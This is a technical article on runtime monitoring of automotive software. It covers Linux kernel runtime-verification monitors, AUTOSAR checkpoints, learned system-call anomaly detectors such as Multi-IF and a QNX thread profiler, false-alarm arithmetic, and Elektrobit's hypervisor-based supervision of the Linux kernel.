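A list of permitted calls does not specify their order or timing. Suppose a control process reads sensor data, computes a steering command and writes it to the actuator interface 100 times a second. If it writes before it reads, or stops writing, it still makes only permitted calls.

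A state machine, or automaton, can express the missing requirements. It has a set of states, a set of events, a starting state and a table of permitted transitions. Any event without an entry for the current state is a violation. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'trace-rv-v7.1'*, which added timed rules of this kind to Linux 7.1, distinguishes guards from invariants. A guard is a condition that the monitor checks when an event occurs. An invariant applies while the system remains in a state, so the monitor can report a violation even if no further event occurs.

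The table below gives a possible rule for the control process. A clock measures the time since the current cycle began, and each time limit is an invariant.

| State | Permitted event | Next state | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | The timer for the next cycle expires, and the clock restarts at zero | Reading | 10.5 ms |
| Reading | A `read` from the sensor returns complete data | Computing | 10 ms |
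| Computing | A `write` to the actuator interface succeeds | Idle | 10 ms |

The process sets the timer itself by calling `clock_nanosleep`, which puts it to sleep until the next cycle. If it crashed after its `write`, it would never set another timer. The limit on Idle lets the monitor detect this, while allowing the timer to be up to half a millisecond late.

The monitor uses file descriptors to pick out the sensor and actuator calls and ignores unrelated ones, such as requests for memory. A failed or incomplete `read` leaves the monitor in the Reading state. The computation makes no system calls, so the monitor checks only that it fits between the `read` and the `write`.

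In a normal cycle, the `read` might finish after 0.4 milliseconds and the `write` after 6. If the process writes at 0.2 milliseconds, before it has read anything, the monitor immediately reports a `write` in the Reading state. The vehicle may have received a command computed from old data.

Now suppose the computation gets stuck. The `read` finishes at 0.4 milliseconds as usual, but no `write` follows. At 10 milliseconds the monitor reports that the control process is still in Computing, that the time limit has expired and that the last accepted event was the `read`.

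A guard on the `write` would not have worked as well. If the `write` came at 14 milliseconds, the guard would not report the delay until then, and if the process never wrote again, it would report nothing. The Linux kernel documentation describes the same flaw in a rule for tasks waiting for the processor, where a task that never runs does not break the rule if the rule uses a guard. Invariants add more overhead than guards because each one needs a timer, and the overhead can be noticeable when every task on the machine needs a precise timer.

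### Runtime verification in the Linux kernel

Linux has had a framework for such rules since 2022. The kernel developer Rostedt (2022) submitted it in *[GIT PULL v2.5] tracing*, where he described it as necessary for running Linux on safety-critical systems. A developer writes the rule, a tool generates most of the monitor's code, and the developer connects the rule's events to kernel tracepoints. If the system breaks the rule, the monitor can print a message or trigger a kernel panic, which stops the whole system. These monitors run inside the kernel, so they cannot supervise it independently.

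Many of these monitors check the kernel itself, but a collection called `rtapp` checks real-time applications. Its developers first tried to write the rules as automata, but the results were complicated, hard to understand and error-prone, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/trace/rv/monitors/rtapp/Kconfig*. The developers then switched to linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic.

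The simplest rule is `always (RT imply not PAGEFAULT)`, meaning that a real-time thread must never cause a page fault. A page fault occurs when a program uses memory that is not ready, for example because the kernel has not yet assigned physical memory, and the thread then has to wait for the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Real-time application monitors* warns that the check can miss this flaw if the memory happens to be available during a test. It suggests testing under a memory shortage and fixing the flaw with `mlock` or `mlockall`, system calls that keep a program's memory in RAM.

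Another rule restricts how a real-time thread may sleep. The documentation accepts three main methods:

- `clock_nanosleep`, to wait for the next cycle
- certain futex calls, which threads use to wait for one another
- `epoll_wait`, to wait for events such as the arrival of data

The rule also checks the arguments of `clock_nanosleep`. The thread must give an absolute wake-up time because errors accumulate with relative delays. If each cycle of the control process added 50 microseconds of delay, the process would be a full 10-millisecond cycle behind after two seconds. The thread must also avoid the clock that keeps calendar time, since a time correction could move its wake-up.

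Under the "until" part of the rule, the sleeping thread must not run again until a suitable source has woken it, such as a hardware interrupt or a thread of equal or higher priority. If a lower-priority thread wakes it, the thread may have been waiting for less important work, a problem known as priority inversion.

Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*), adds a separate check for such wake-ups. The sleep check records what the sleeping thread was doing, and the new check records what the thread that woke it was doing. Developers can use both records to trace the cause.

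The list of accepted methods has changed. An earlier version of *Real-time application monitors*, by the kernel developer Cao, accepted only one clock and did not include `epoll_wait`. Linux 7.1 added the call to the list after kernel changes made it suitable for real-time use. A list written for a new kernel may therefore permit a call that causes delays on an older one.

In a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, Cao (2025) asked whether developers could ever agree on a definitive list of safe interfaces, and whether the monitors should warn about threads that wait inside `read`. Under the current rule, the GNSS driver node would cause a warning if it ran at real-time priority and waited for the receiver inside `read`. It could avoid the warning by waiting in `epoll_wait` before calling `read`. The Linux kernel documentation presents the checks as an aid to developers, who must assess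 each warning themselves.

Linux 7.1 also added `nomiss`, which checks that tasks under the kernel's deadline scheduler finish on time. It counts a task as finished when it sleeps, gives up the processor or uses up its allotted processor time. A control process that used up its allotted time before calling `write` could therefore pass this check and still break the 10-millisecond rule.

A proposed monitor called `tlob` is closer to that rule. Yang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/4] rv/tlob*, suggests it for uses that include perception and planning in driver-assistance systems. A developer marks the start and end of a section of code and sets a time budget, and the kernel reports a violation if the budget expires before the section ends. The fourth version (Yang, 2026, *[PATCH v4 0/8] rv/tlob*) also reports how long the task spent running, waiting for the processor and sleeping. If the control process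 had run for 3 milliseconds and waited 7 milliseconds for the processor, the developer would look first at the scheduling rather than the computation.

### Checkpoints in AUTOSAR

AUTOSAR's supervision also relies on marked points in the program, called checkpoints. These are function calls that developers insert to report how far execution has got. A supervising component then checks the reports in up to three ways. Alive supervision counts a checkpoint's reports in a given period, deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, and logical supervision compares the order of checkpoints with a permitted sequence.

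For the control process, developers could place checkpoints after the `read`, the computation and the `write`. Logical supervision would detect a `write` before a `read`, deadline supervision a slow computation, and alive supervision a stopped process. Together, these checks would approximate the 10-millisecond rule.

Checkpoints can reveal progress that system calls do not. For example, a developer could put one after the step that checks the planned path for collisions, which may make no system calls. However, a checkpoint shows only that execution reached that line. If a `write` call fails and the program ignores the error, the next checkpoint still reports as usual, while a call monitor can detect the error code. Checkpoints also require changes to the source code, and a hijacked program could report them falsely.

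### A monitoring module for connected vehicles

A monitoring module for connected vehicles, published online on 23 September 2025, combines system-call rules with resource limits. A configuration file lists the critical processes and their limits. The module monitors system calls through kernel-event callbacks, which are functions that run when a selected event occurs. It concentrates on calls that change file permissions or run shell commands, so it checks for suspicious actions rather than enforcing a complete list of permitted calls.

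The other part of the module polls `/proc`, a directory where Linux provides information about running processes. It looks for excessive processor use, steadily growing memory use and unstable numbers of open files. These checks can reveal a memory leak even when no individual call breaks a rule. The module can also restart a failed process.

The module's developers allow call monitoring less than 2% of one processor core and 5 MB of virtual memory. Two percent of a core is 20 milliseconds of processor time per second, enough to capture about 5,400 calls per second if each takes 3.7 microseconds, as in the simple eBPF design. Watching only selected calls makes it easier to stay within these limits. The developers also mention adjusting the polling frequency to improve performance, so it is unclear how soon an alarm follows a call.

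More seriously, the published pseudocode for checking processes treats three process states as abnormal: D (uninterruptible sleep), Z (a process that has ended but still has an entry in the process table) and T (stopped or traced). Uninterruptible sleep is often normal. A localization process may enter it briefly while reading a map from storage.

A second check is supposed to confirm the abnormal state before the module raises an alarm, but in the pseudocode it always returns true. A comment marks this as an example, so the working software may include a real check. If a developer used the code as published, a healthy process that spent 1% of its time in state D would cause a false alarm in about 1% of polls, or roughly one every 100 seconds at one poll per second. A better confirmation step would raise the alarm only if the process stayed in state D beyond a time limit.

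The check could also miss a deadlock, in which two threads wait for each other forever. Such threads are usually in ordinary sleep, which the pseudocode accepts, and they use almost no processor time. The 10-millisecond rule would detect a deadlock in the control process within one cycle.

The developers tested the module on Linux 5.4.10. In one test, they raised the system's load to nearly 100%. The module kept recording the resource use of important processes and restarted a failed service, whereas monitoring in a simpler comparison system became distorted. In another, they used code injection and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control through a connection that the victim's computer opens. The module detected unauthorized access to system files and identified the attacker's network address, port and process.

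These tests show that the functions can work, but they don't provide a detection rate or a false alarm rate, which would require many abnormal and normal traces. The same publication reports that its defences stopped 117 of 122 attack cases (95.9%), but this result is for the wider defence system and came mainly from a component that varies the memory layout and libraries of programs so that attacks fail. That component can stop an attack even if the monitor detects nothing.

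## Learning what normal call sequences look like

Engineers can record system-call traces while the driving software runs normally, fit a model to them, and have the monitor raise an alarm when a new trace does not fit the model. Unlike writing rules, this does not require anyone to foresee the failure. However, an alarm means only that the trace was unusual compared with the recordings.

### Short sequences

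The idea comes from computer security in the 1990s. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues observed in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996) that a program rarely produces the same complete trace twice, but that the order of its calls over short stretches is very consistent. They described normal behaviour by recording which calls follow which within a few positions, ignoring arguments, timing and the computation between calls.

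Two years later, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, used a list of exact sequences instead. Suppose that a program produces this trace in normal operation, where `mmap` maps a file or other memory into the program's address space:

`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap`

Sliding a window of three calls along the trace gives four distinct sequences:

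- `open, read, mmap`
- `read, mmap, mmap`
- `mmap, mmap, open`
- `mmap, open, read`

If a later trace has `mmap` in place of the second `read`, two of its five windows, `mmap, open, mmap` and `open, mmap, mmap`, are missing from the list. Each differs from its closest match in one position. Engineers can set a threshold on the number of differing positions so that the monitor ignores small deviations.

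The lists of normal sequences for real programs turned out to be short. Hofmeyr and colleagues ran the mail program `sendmail` on 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million calls but only 1,318 distinct sequences of length ten. The 53 kinds of call in those sequences could form about 10<sup>17</sup> different sequences of that length.

They also measured false alarms on a working system by tracing 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. With 700 jobs as training data, the method raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. With 1,400 jobs, the rate fell by half. Some of these alarms came from problems that an administrator would want to know about even though they weren't attacks, such as a print job so large that the program ran out of disk space for its log.

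### The Multi-IF method

Cheng and colleagues adapted the short-sequence idea to Autoware in *Multi-IF*. Their method has five steps.

1. Run one partition under clean conditions and cut its call trace into one-second pieces.
2. Extract every k-gram, meaning every run of k consecutive calls, from the training traces. The set of distinct k-grams of one length is a cluster, written Γ<sub>k</sub>.
3. Score each trace against each cluster. The score is the number of places where the trace matches a k-gram in the cluster, divided by the number of calls in the trace.
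4. Choose which lengths k to use.
5. Train a classifier on the scores of the normal traces.

For a trace π with |π| calls, the score in step 3 is

f<sub>k</sub>(π) = matches / |π|

In the paper's example, Γ<sub>3</sub> contains four 3-grams: (22, 1, 1), (0, 22, 23), (1, 96, 1) and (96, 5, 128). The new trace is 0, 22, 23, 1, 5, 96, 5, 128, 4, 34. It contains (0, 22, 23) and (96, 5, 128) once each and neither of the others. Two matches in ten calls give a score of 0.2.

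The score measures how much of the trace is familiar, but not which patterns occurred or how often, so a program stuck repeating one familiar pattern could score as well as a healthy one. However, the score keeps the classifier's input small. *Multi-IF* needs one number per chosen pattern length, whereas an earlier method that counted every pattern separately needed 142,190 numbers per trace for patterns of up to six calls.

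Taken literally, the formula gives each training trace a score of (|π| − k + 1)/|π|, which depends only on the trace's length, because every k-gram in the trace belongs to its cluster by construction. For k = 1, this score is always 1. Yet the reported false alarm rates for k = 1 vary from 0% to 51% with the classifier's settings, which would be hard to explain if all the training scores were identical. The experiments probably used a slightly different calculation, and anyone repeating them would need to check the code.

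### One-class classification

Developers of driving software have many normal traces but few examples of failures, and an ordinary classifier learns from both. A one-class support vector machine learns from normal examples alone. It treats each trace as a point whose coordinates are the trace's scores and draws a boundary around the region where the normal points lie.

Cheng and colleagues used a version that compares a new point x with the training points x<sub>i</sub>:

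s(x) = Σ α<sub>i</sub> exp(−μ‖x − x<sub>i</sub>‖²)

Each term is largest when x equals its training point and shrinks as the distance between them grows. The constant μ controls how fast it shrinks. Training sets the weights α<sub>i</sub>, many of which are zero, and a threshold ρ. The monitor flags the trace if s(x) is less than ρ.

The developer also sets a parameter ν (nu), which limits the share of training traces that can fall outside the boundary. With 240 training traces and ν = 0.01, at most two can fall outside. A larger ν gives a tighter boundary, which usually detects more abnormal traces but also raises more false alarms.

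### The Autoware localization test

For their first test, Cheng and colleagues ran Autoware on a workstation with sample data the Autoware project had recorded in Japan. They captured 479 normal one-second traces from the GNSS localization partition, about eight minutes in all. They trained the classifier on 240 of them and kept the rest for testing.

They then added a malicious program, which they had built from a legitimate monitoring agent, and recorded 479 abnormal traces. The table gives results for ν = 0.01. The last column is the false alarm rate multiplied by 3,600, the number of one-second windows in an hour.

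| Sequence lengths used | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.33% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 37.16% | 2.92% | 105 |
| 4 | 99.79% | 1.25% | 45 |
| 5 | 100% | 8.33% | 300 |
| 8 | 100% | 75% | 2,700 |
| 1 and 8 together | 100% | 0.42% | 15 |

With very short sequences, the classifier missed most of the abnormal traces, presumably because the malicious program used mostly familiar calls. With long sequences, it flagged most of the normal test traces as abnormal, because four minutes of training traces cannot contain every normal run of eight calls. With 4-grams alone, it missed one abnormal trace out of 479 and raised three false alarms.

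Cheng and colleagues reduced the false alarms by giving the classifier the scores for several sequence lengths at once. They first tested each length separately to find where longer sequences stopped helping, which left lengths 1 to 8. They then tried all 247 combinations of two or more lengths. Several performed equally well, so they chose the shortest combination, lengths 1 and 8. The benefit came from drawing one boundary around both scores, since letting two separate classifiers vote on the same two lengths gave a false alarm rate of 73%.

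A second test used the partition that loads and broadcasts maps, with data from the team's own car in a Singapore car park. The data comprised 150 normal traces for training, 150 normal traces for testing and 300 abnormal traces from the same malicious program. Combining lengths 1, 2 and 5 worked best, detecting every abnormal trace with one false alarm. The best lengths therefore differ between programs, and developers have to repeat the search for each program.

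Both results are probably optimistic. Although Cheng and colleagues used cross-validation during training to limit overfitting, they picked the winning combinations by their scores on the test traces. The hundreds of abnormal traces also came from a single program, so they are closer to one attack observed many times than to hundreds of attacks. That program added calls of its own, and the abnormal localization traces were 16% longer on average than the normal ones. A monitor that only counted calls per second might have caught many of them, but Cheng and colleagues did not include this comparison.

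### From 1.25% to 45 alarms an hour

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when the monitor makes decisions often. At one decision per second, a rate of 1.25% produces 45 false alarms an hour. The combined classifier's single false alarm corresponds to 15 an hour for localization, and the mapping classifier's to 24. A vehicle running both would have 39 an hour.

False alarms are a worse problem because real attacks and failures are rare. If a vehicle suffers one detectable attack in 10,000 hours of driving, a monitor with 15 false alarms an hour would raise 150,000 false alarms for every real one. No driver or automatic fallback could stop the car for every alarm.

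The test was also too short to demonstrate a much lower rate. Suppose that the classifier had raised no alarms at all in 240 normal windows. If the true false alarm rate is p and the windows are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)<sup>240</sup>

This probability falls to 5% when p is 1.24%. So with 95% confidence, even a perfect score would rule out only rates above 1.24%, or about 45 alarms an hour. One alarm in 240 windows is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, or about 70 an hour. Neighbouring seconds of the same drive tend to be similar, so the windows contain less information than the independent windows assumed in this calculation.

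As a rule of thumb, if a test of normal driving produces no alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is three divided by the length of the test. Showing that the rate is below one per hour therefore takes about three hours of driving without an alarm, and showing that it is below one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours, preferably on varied roads and in varied weather.

A monitor could also wait for several suspicious windows in a row before it reacts. If windows were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce 45 alarms an hour to about one every two hours. But an unfamiliar situation often lasts longer than a second, so it would set off consecutive alarms. Waiting also delays the vehicle's reaction to a real failure.

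### Results on ADFA-LD

Cheng and colleagues recognized that Autoware might be an easy case because its programs are periodic and have fairly simple control logic, so they also tried the method on ADFA-LD, a public set of Linux traces that the Australian Defence Force Academy released in 2013. Its attacks resemble normal activity more closely than those in older collections do. The dataset has 833 normal traces for training, 4,372 more for testing and 746 attack traces.

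*Multi-IF* detected 83.6% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 18.9%. It detected about 624 attack traces, missed 122 and raised about 826 false alarms, so most of its alarms were false. The table compares it with methods published between 2013 and 2019, using the figures *Multi-IF* quotes from each publication.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
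| *Multi-IF* | 83.6% | 18.9% | Minutes |
| Matching traces with pieces of normal ones | 80% | 19% | Minutes |
| Patterns that can skip over calls | 80% | 15% | Weeks |
| Four simple statistics per trace | 78% | 21% | Seconds |
| Frequencies of short sequences | 70% | 20% | Seconds |
| Nearest neighbours and clustering | 60% | 20% | Seconds |

The method that took weeks had the fewest false alarms, and *Multi-IF* had the highest detection rate. Neither is clearly more accurate, because either could probably trade some detections for fewer false alarms by moving its threshold. *Multi-IF* is much faster, which matters for software that changes often.

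The false alarm rate for ADFA-LD is about 45 times the rate for Autoware localization. Part of the difference is probably due to driving software being repetitive, and much of the rest may be due to the use of a single, rather noisy malicious program. An attacker who imitated the localization program's normal calls would be a harder test than either.

### The Carleton detector for QNX

QNX, a real-time operating system used in many production cars, needs a different kind of trace. *Thread Homeostasis* (Alsharnouby, 2019), a master's thesis at Carleton University, describes a detector built for QNX. Anil Somayaji, one of the inventors of the short-sequence method, supervised the thesis.

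QNX has a very small kernel, with only 88 true system calls in version 7.0. Other services, such as the file system and the process manager, run as ordinary processes, and programs request them by sending messages. For example, a program starts another by sending a message to the process manager. A plain trace would show this as the same message-sending call that the program uses for many other purposes.

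The detector therefore adds information about each message to the sequence. It records the recipient and the first 16 bits of the message, which identify the type of request when the message is a request to the QNX system. It ignores the rest, because constantly changing contents would make every sequence look new. Like the 1996 method, it stores pairs of calls and the distance between them. It uses a window of eight.

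It also keeps a separate profile for each thread, a strand of execution within a process. The scheduler sets the order in which threads run, so a combined trace can change even if every thread behaves as usual. In an early experiment with one profile per process, a test program with four threads took almost twice as long to learn as the same program with one thread.

The QNX kernel can interrupt a low-priority thread during a system call and restart the call later. When the detector recorded calls at entry, it recorded restarted calls twice. In a test program, 4.3% of the recorded calls were these duplicates, and they appeared at unpredictable points. A trial on the sensor software ran for three days without reaching a stable profile. Recording calls at exit removed the duplicates.

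#### False alarms in the replayed drives

QNX had recorded data from its demonstration vehicle's sensors, including camera, lidar, radar and satellite positioning. Alsharnouby replayed it on a small desktop computer that ran the sensor service, the display and storage software, and Parallax, a program that detects objects such as pedestrians. Legal and ethical concerns ruled out a test on the moving vehicle.

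The detector trained on seven recordings until it had found no new patterns for 12 hours. It then ran on six other recordings for 12 hours each. It raised no false alarms on the sensor service, Parallax or the display process, three on the graphics driver and seven on the USB storage driver, for a total of ten in 72 hours.

This is far fewer alarms than in the Autoware tests, but the two results are hard to compare because each recording lasted 5 to 15 seconds and played in a loop. The 72 hours therefore contained at most a minute and a half of distinct driving. In longer preliminary runs, new alarms stopped appearing after about three hours, so running the loop for longer lowers the apparent alarm rate without exposing the software to new driving.

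The alarms revealed a difficulty with some programs that use a pool of threads sharing a queue of tasks. A thread that was idle during training may take on work later, and its profile then lacks the patterns for that work. More training data reduced the problem. Alsharnouby also proposed a shared profile for each pool, which would not depend on which thread received a task.

#### Reactions to faults and harmless changes

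Alsharnouby's thesis describes several brief tests in which something about the system changed. It gives no overall detection rate because Alsharnouby did not inject software faults systematically.

| Change | Unfamiliar calls |
|---|---|
| Both camera recordings deleted during a run | 9 in the storage driver and 10 in the sensor service |
| All sensors except one camera removed before the start | 3.9% of calls in one Parallax thread |
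| Fan off and the computer wrapped in clothing | Up to 0.12% of a thread's calls, in four processes |
| One key pressed | 18 in Parallax |
| Mouse connected and moved for a few seconds | More than 2,500 in five processes |
| Remote-login service started earlier than usual | Every call |

The overheating result is promising because the detector had no temperature sensor. It reacted to changes in how the programs behaved as the machine slowed down. For example, the graphics driver created an additional thread.

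Harmless changes, however, caused some of the strongest reactions. Moving a mouse produced many more unfamiliar calls than deleting the camera data. Changing the start-up order affected everything because the profiles identified message recipients by process number, and the numbers had changed. Matching recipients by name would fix that fault. In general, the number of unfamiliar calls is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is.

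The detector used an average of 1.2% of the processor and 4.5 MB of memory, even though the display process alone sent about 70,000 messages a second. An early version used up to 20% of the processor and could not keep up with the trace. Most of the improvement came from changing the kernel to deliver one compact record per call. QNX estimates that its tracing version of the kernel adds about another 2%.

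### Rare but legitimate situations

Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behaviour from legal behaviour. Legal behaviour is anything a program's code permits, including many paths the program seldom takes, such as its response to a full disk. The researchers left these rare paths out of the normal profile because an unusual path often indicates a problem that an administrator should fix.

Like a call list built from test runs, a learned model of normal call sequences may flag a correct response to a disconnected satellite receiver if the receiver never disconnected during training. An emergency manoeuvre could also trigger a false alarm if it runs code that ordinary journeys never use. The alarm would then come when people's safety most depends on the driving software continuing to work.

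Developers can provoke many such situations during training by disconnecting sensors, filling disks and overloading the processor. When Alsharnouby used QNX's own stress tests to train the storage driver's profile, the driver's false alarms disappeared in the preliminary runs, but a few returned in the final tests. Each added situation also makes the profile more permissive. If a loose cable keeps disconnecting a receiver, a monitor that has learned the reconnection sequence may accept it every time.

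Another approach is to consider the state of the whole computer. *Online Anomaly Detection for Reconfigurable Self-X Real-Time Operating Systems* (Stahl, 2015) addresses systems that reorganize themselves while running, so new behaviour is often legitimate. Stahl's detector evaluates call sequences together with operating-system signals such as scheduling, memory use and communication. Such a detector can treat a new sequence as less suspicious on a healthy system than during a memory shortage. Stahl tested the detector on a small simulated robot. On a car, it would still have to catch dangerous errors that leave the operating system healthy.

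### Faults in the training data

A learned monitor classifies whatever was common during training as normal, including faults. For example, if a faulty device driver loses its connection every few minutes and recovers while engineers are recording the normal traces, the recovery sequence becomes part of the model, and the monitor will not flag the same fault on the road.

*Multi-IF* is sensitive to this kind of contamination because it adds every k-gram from the training traces to a cluster, even those that occur only once. The parameter ν lets the classifier leave a few unusual traces outside its boundary, but their k-grams remain in the clusters and count as familiar in later traces. Removing very rare k-grams would help against isolated faults but would cause more false alarms in rare legitimate situations.

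Hofmeyr and colleagues could check their printing data for the one intrusion they planned to test, because that intrusion required 1,000 print jobs in quick succession. They acknowledged that this check does not work for unknown attacks. An isolated test environment keeps intruders out, but it may lack some of the normal variety of the real environment and does not remove bugs already in the software.

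Alsharnouby suggests training the detector during the verification tests that safety-critical software has to undergo anyway. Engineers watch the system closely during these tests and check its outputs by other means, so they have a better chance of noticing a fault before it enters the profile. The detector can also help with the testing, since unfamiliar sequences in a late test probably mean that the earlier tests missed some of the software's behaviour.

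Learning on the road is riskier than training offline. An earlier detector by Somayaji, called pH, continued to update its profiles during use. If a program produced more than a set number of anomalies, pH treated its earlier training as incomplete and began to accept the new behaviour. A second limit was meant to prevent it from learning attacks, which tend to produce anomalies in dense bursts, but a fault that produced occasional anomalies over a long period could still be learned as normal. Cheng and colleagues chose to retrain offline because a rare normal trace is difficult to tell from a real threat.

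### Retraining after an update

Forrest and colleagues noted that a profile is specific to a software version, configuration and pattern of use. Hofmeyr and colleagues compared profiles of the same printing program at MIT and the University of New Mexico, running on the same operating system. In one comparison, the two sites shared only 141 sequences, which was 40% of New Mexico's list and 29% of MIT's. Both profiles detected the test intrusion through almost the same unfamiliar sequences, but a profile from one site could have raised many false alarms at the other. Two cars of the same model with different sensors or optional equipment might have the same problem.

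The computation is quick. For the localization partition, extracting the sequences took just under seven minutes on a workstation, and training and testing all 247 combinations took about eight seconds. The mapping partition took about a minute and a half in total.

Recording enough normal behaviour takes longer than the seven minutes of computation. The active threads of the main programs in the Carleton study needed 1.8 hours on average to reach a stable profile, and the slowest needed 13 hours, even though they were processing the same few seconds of driving repeatedly. Engineers then have to measure the new model's false alarm rate, which takes 3,000 hours of driving if they want evidence of fewer than one alarm per 1,000 hours. A carmaker could spread this driving over a test fleet, with the new model's alarms recorded but disconnected from the vehicle's controls.

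*Multi-IF* trains its classifier only on normal traces, but it also needs abnormal ones because Cheng and colleagues used the detection rate to choose the sequence lengths and ν. After an update, developers can keep the old settings, which may no longer suit the program, or run the malicious program again on the new version to choose new ones. *Guardauto*, which uses a similar classifier, has the same problem.

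Keeping a separate model for each partition limits how much must be recorded again after a software update. If an update changes only the path planner, the localization model may remain valid. An update to a shared library, the middleware or the kernel may affect many programs at once, and all of their models then need new recordings.

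## Supervising the kernel from outside

A kernel supervisor trusts the safety application, because engineers developed it to a safety standard, and checks the kernel, which reverses the usual roles in call monitoring. The main example for cars is EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications, which the automotive software company Elektrobit developed with emlix, a Linux specialist. In *Bridging the Gap Between Open-Source Software and Automotive Safety Standards* (Electronic Design, 2025), an Elektrobit manager estimates that the Linux kernel receives about 500 security patches a year, which helps explain why the company would rather not certify the kernel itself.

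### Two views of the same memory

An ordinary Linux kernel can write to every application's memory, and must do so for calls such as `read`. Elektrobit restricts this access with features of Arm processors, which have several privilege levels. Applications run at level 0, the kernel at level 1 and the hypervisor at level 2. Software at one level cannot access resources reserved for a higher one.

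The hypervisor uses its higher privilege level to control address translation. Programs use virtual addresses. The kernel's tables translate these into what the kernel treats as physical addresses, and a second set of tables, which only the hypervisor can change, translates those into real locations in memory. *Tomorrow is now* (Armbruster, 2025) describes two versions of the hypervisor's tables. One applies while the safety application runs and gives it full use of its own memory. The other applies while the kernel runs. *Making it possible to build safe and secure systems with Linux* (Arrighetti and Armbruster, 2025) says this second version lets the kernel read the application's memory but not write to it or execute code in it.

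Part of a running program's state is in the processor's registers, which hold intermediate results and the address of the next instruction, so intact memory alone is not enough. When the kernel pauses one program to run another, it saves the registers and later restores them. An error in either step could make the safety application skip an instruction or continue with a wrong number. The supervisor therefore checks the restored registers before the application resumes. Javaid (2025), in *Hypervisors are scary, So why use them for enabling Linux*, lists duplicate data objects for each virtual processor among the things the hypervisor must provide, which would give the supervisor its own copy to compare against.

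The protection also depends on having the right program in memory, so the hypervisor and supervisor check that Linux loads and initializes the application's memory correctly. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car middleware, has integrated a public version of the product and documents some of the rules for using it. A build tool marks each safety application for supervision by adding a checksum to the header of its program file. Only a safety process can start another safety process, so the chain must begin with the first process that Linux runs. Each application must also check that the supervisor has registered it, because otherwise it could run unprotected without anyone noticing.

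### A `read` call and a stray write

Suppose that the GNSS driver node were a safety application. Its `read` call would go through these steps.

1. The node calls `read` with the address of an empty buffer. The processor switches to the kernel, and the kernel's restricted view of memory takes effect.
2. The kernel starts to copy the receiver's bytes into the buffer. The hypervisor's tables mark the buffer as read-only for the kernel, so the processor stops the write and passes control to the hypervisor.
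3. The hypervisor invokes the supervisor, which examines the attempted write.
4. If the write is legitimate, the supervisor and hypervisor carry it out on the kernel's behalf.
5. The kernel returns control to the node. If another program ran while the node was waiting, the supervisor also checks that the kernel restored the node's registers correctly.

Arrighetti and Armbruster do not explain how the supervisor decides whether a write is legitimate. A simple rule would be to compare the write with the node's request and accept only bytes that fall inside the buffer.

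Now suppose a bug in an unrelated driver makes the kernel write to the address where the node keeps its antenna offset. The processor stops this write in the same way, but the node has made no request that would justify it, so the supervisor blocks the write and reports a violation. Without a supervisor, the node would publish shifted positions, and its call trace would look normal.

Elektrobit has demonstrated this kind of detection on an example cockpit system. Schlosser's *Enhancing automotive HPC safety with Linux* describes a test in which the kernel accessed memory it was not allowed to use. The supervisor detected the access and signalled it to an external computer through an output pin. In another test, Elektrobit fed an invalid image into the video stream, and the safety application, rather than the supervisor, detected it and shut the system down. Schlosser does not report how many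 faults the company injected or how many the system missed, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate from the paper.

The overhead is also unclear. A supervised write has to go through the hypervisor, and a 6 MB camera frame copied by the kernel would cover about 1,500 memory pages of 4 KB each. The delay depends on how many writes the supervisor can approve at once. Fraunhofer IKS's *A Linux based OS solution for safety related applications* (2024), a preview of a conference talk about the product, says it uses processing resources efficiently but gives no measurements. Applications can avoid some of the copying by exchanging data through shared memory, as Elektrobit's demonstration programs do.

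### Calls forbidden to safety applications

Some system calls would let the kernel bypass this protection. Eclipse S-CORE's *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications* explains that they allow the kernel to work unsupervised on the application's memory. The project's example program used three of them:

- `ioctl` sends a device-specific command to a driver. Its arguments can mean almost anything, including the address of a structure that contains further addresses, so a supervisor cannot easily tell in general which memory the kernel may change. Developers should use ordinary file operations or another standard kernel interface instead.
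- `clone3` creates processes and threads. Safety applications should create them through the C standard library, which Elektrobit plans to supply in a version that does this safely.
- `madvise` tells the kernel how a program expects to use its memory, so that the kernel can manage it more efficiently. Safety applications gain little from this because the system assigns all their memory in advance.

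Elektrobit's list of permitted calls resembles those used with seccomp, but it protects the program from the kernel, whereas a seccomp list mainly protects the kernel from a compromised program. The product therefore includes a small call monitor alongside its kernel supervisor.

The public development version reports a forbidden call but does not block it. If a safety application calls `clone3`, the console shows `syscall __NR_clone3 (435) is not allowed`, and the call goes ahead. The version in Eclipse S-CORE runs on a single Linux kernel, and a patch to that kernel checks the calls. It helps developers find problems but does not provide the separation from Linux promised for the full product.

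Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications Demo Application* explains that a forbidden call in a production system would put the system into its safe state. A library that calls `madvise` only in a rare situation could therefore stop a safety function on the road even though nothing had damaged the function's memory. Developers would need to find such calls beforehand, for example by static analysis. They also can't treat the public list as final, because Elektrobit warns that it will change. Even the S-CORE example breaks the rules when it starts and stops, because its developers built it with an ordinary standard library.

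### What TÜV Nord assessed

Elektrobit and emlix report that TÜV Nord, a German inspection and certification company, assessed the product for use up to ASIL B and SIL 2, but their descriptions of the result vary. The launch announcement published by Just Auto describes a "positive technical assessment" of a safety element out of context, the same limited category as Red Hat's certificate. In December 2024, Armbruster, who works for emlix, wrote that TÜV Nord had "certified" the suitability of systems using the product. A month later, he described an assessment of a minimum viable product.

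In 2024, Elektrobit called an early version of *EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications* a technological demonstrator and said a full version was still in development. The manager's article in *Electronic Design* mentions a positive assessment of "technical feasibility". As of March 2026, the product page still supported its ASIL B and SIL 2 claim with a footnote citing a "positive technical assessment feasibility report" from TÜV Nord.

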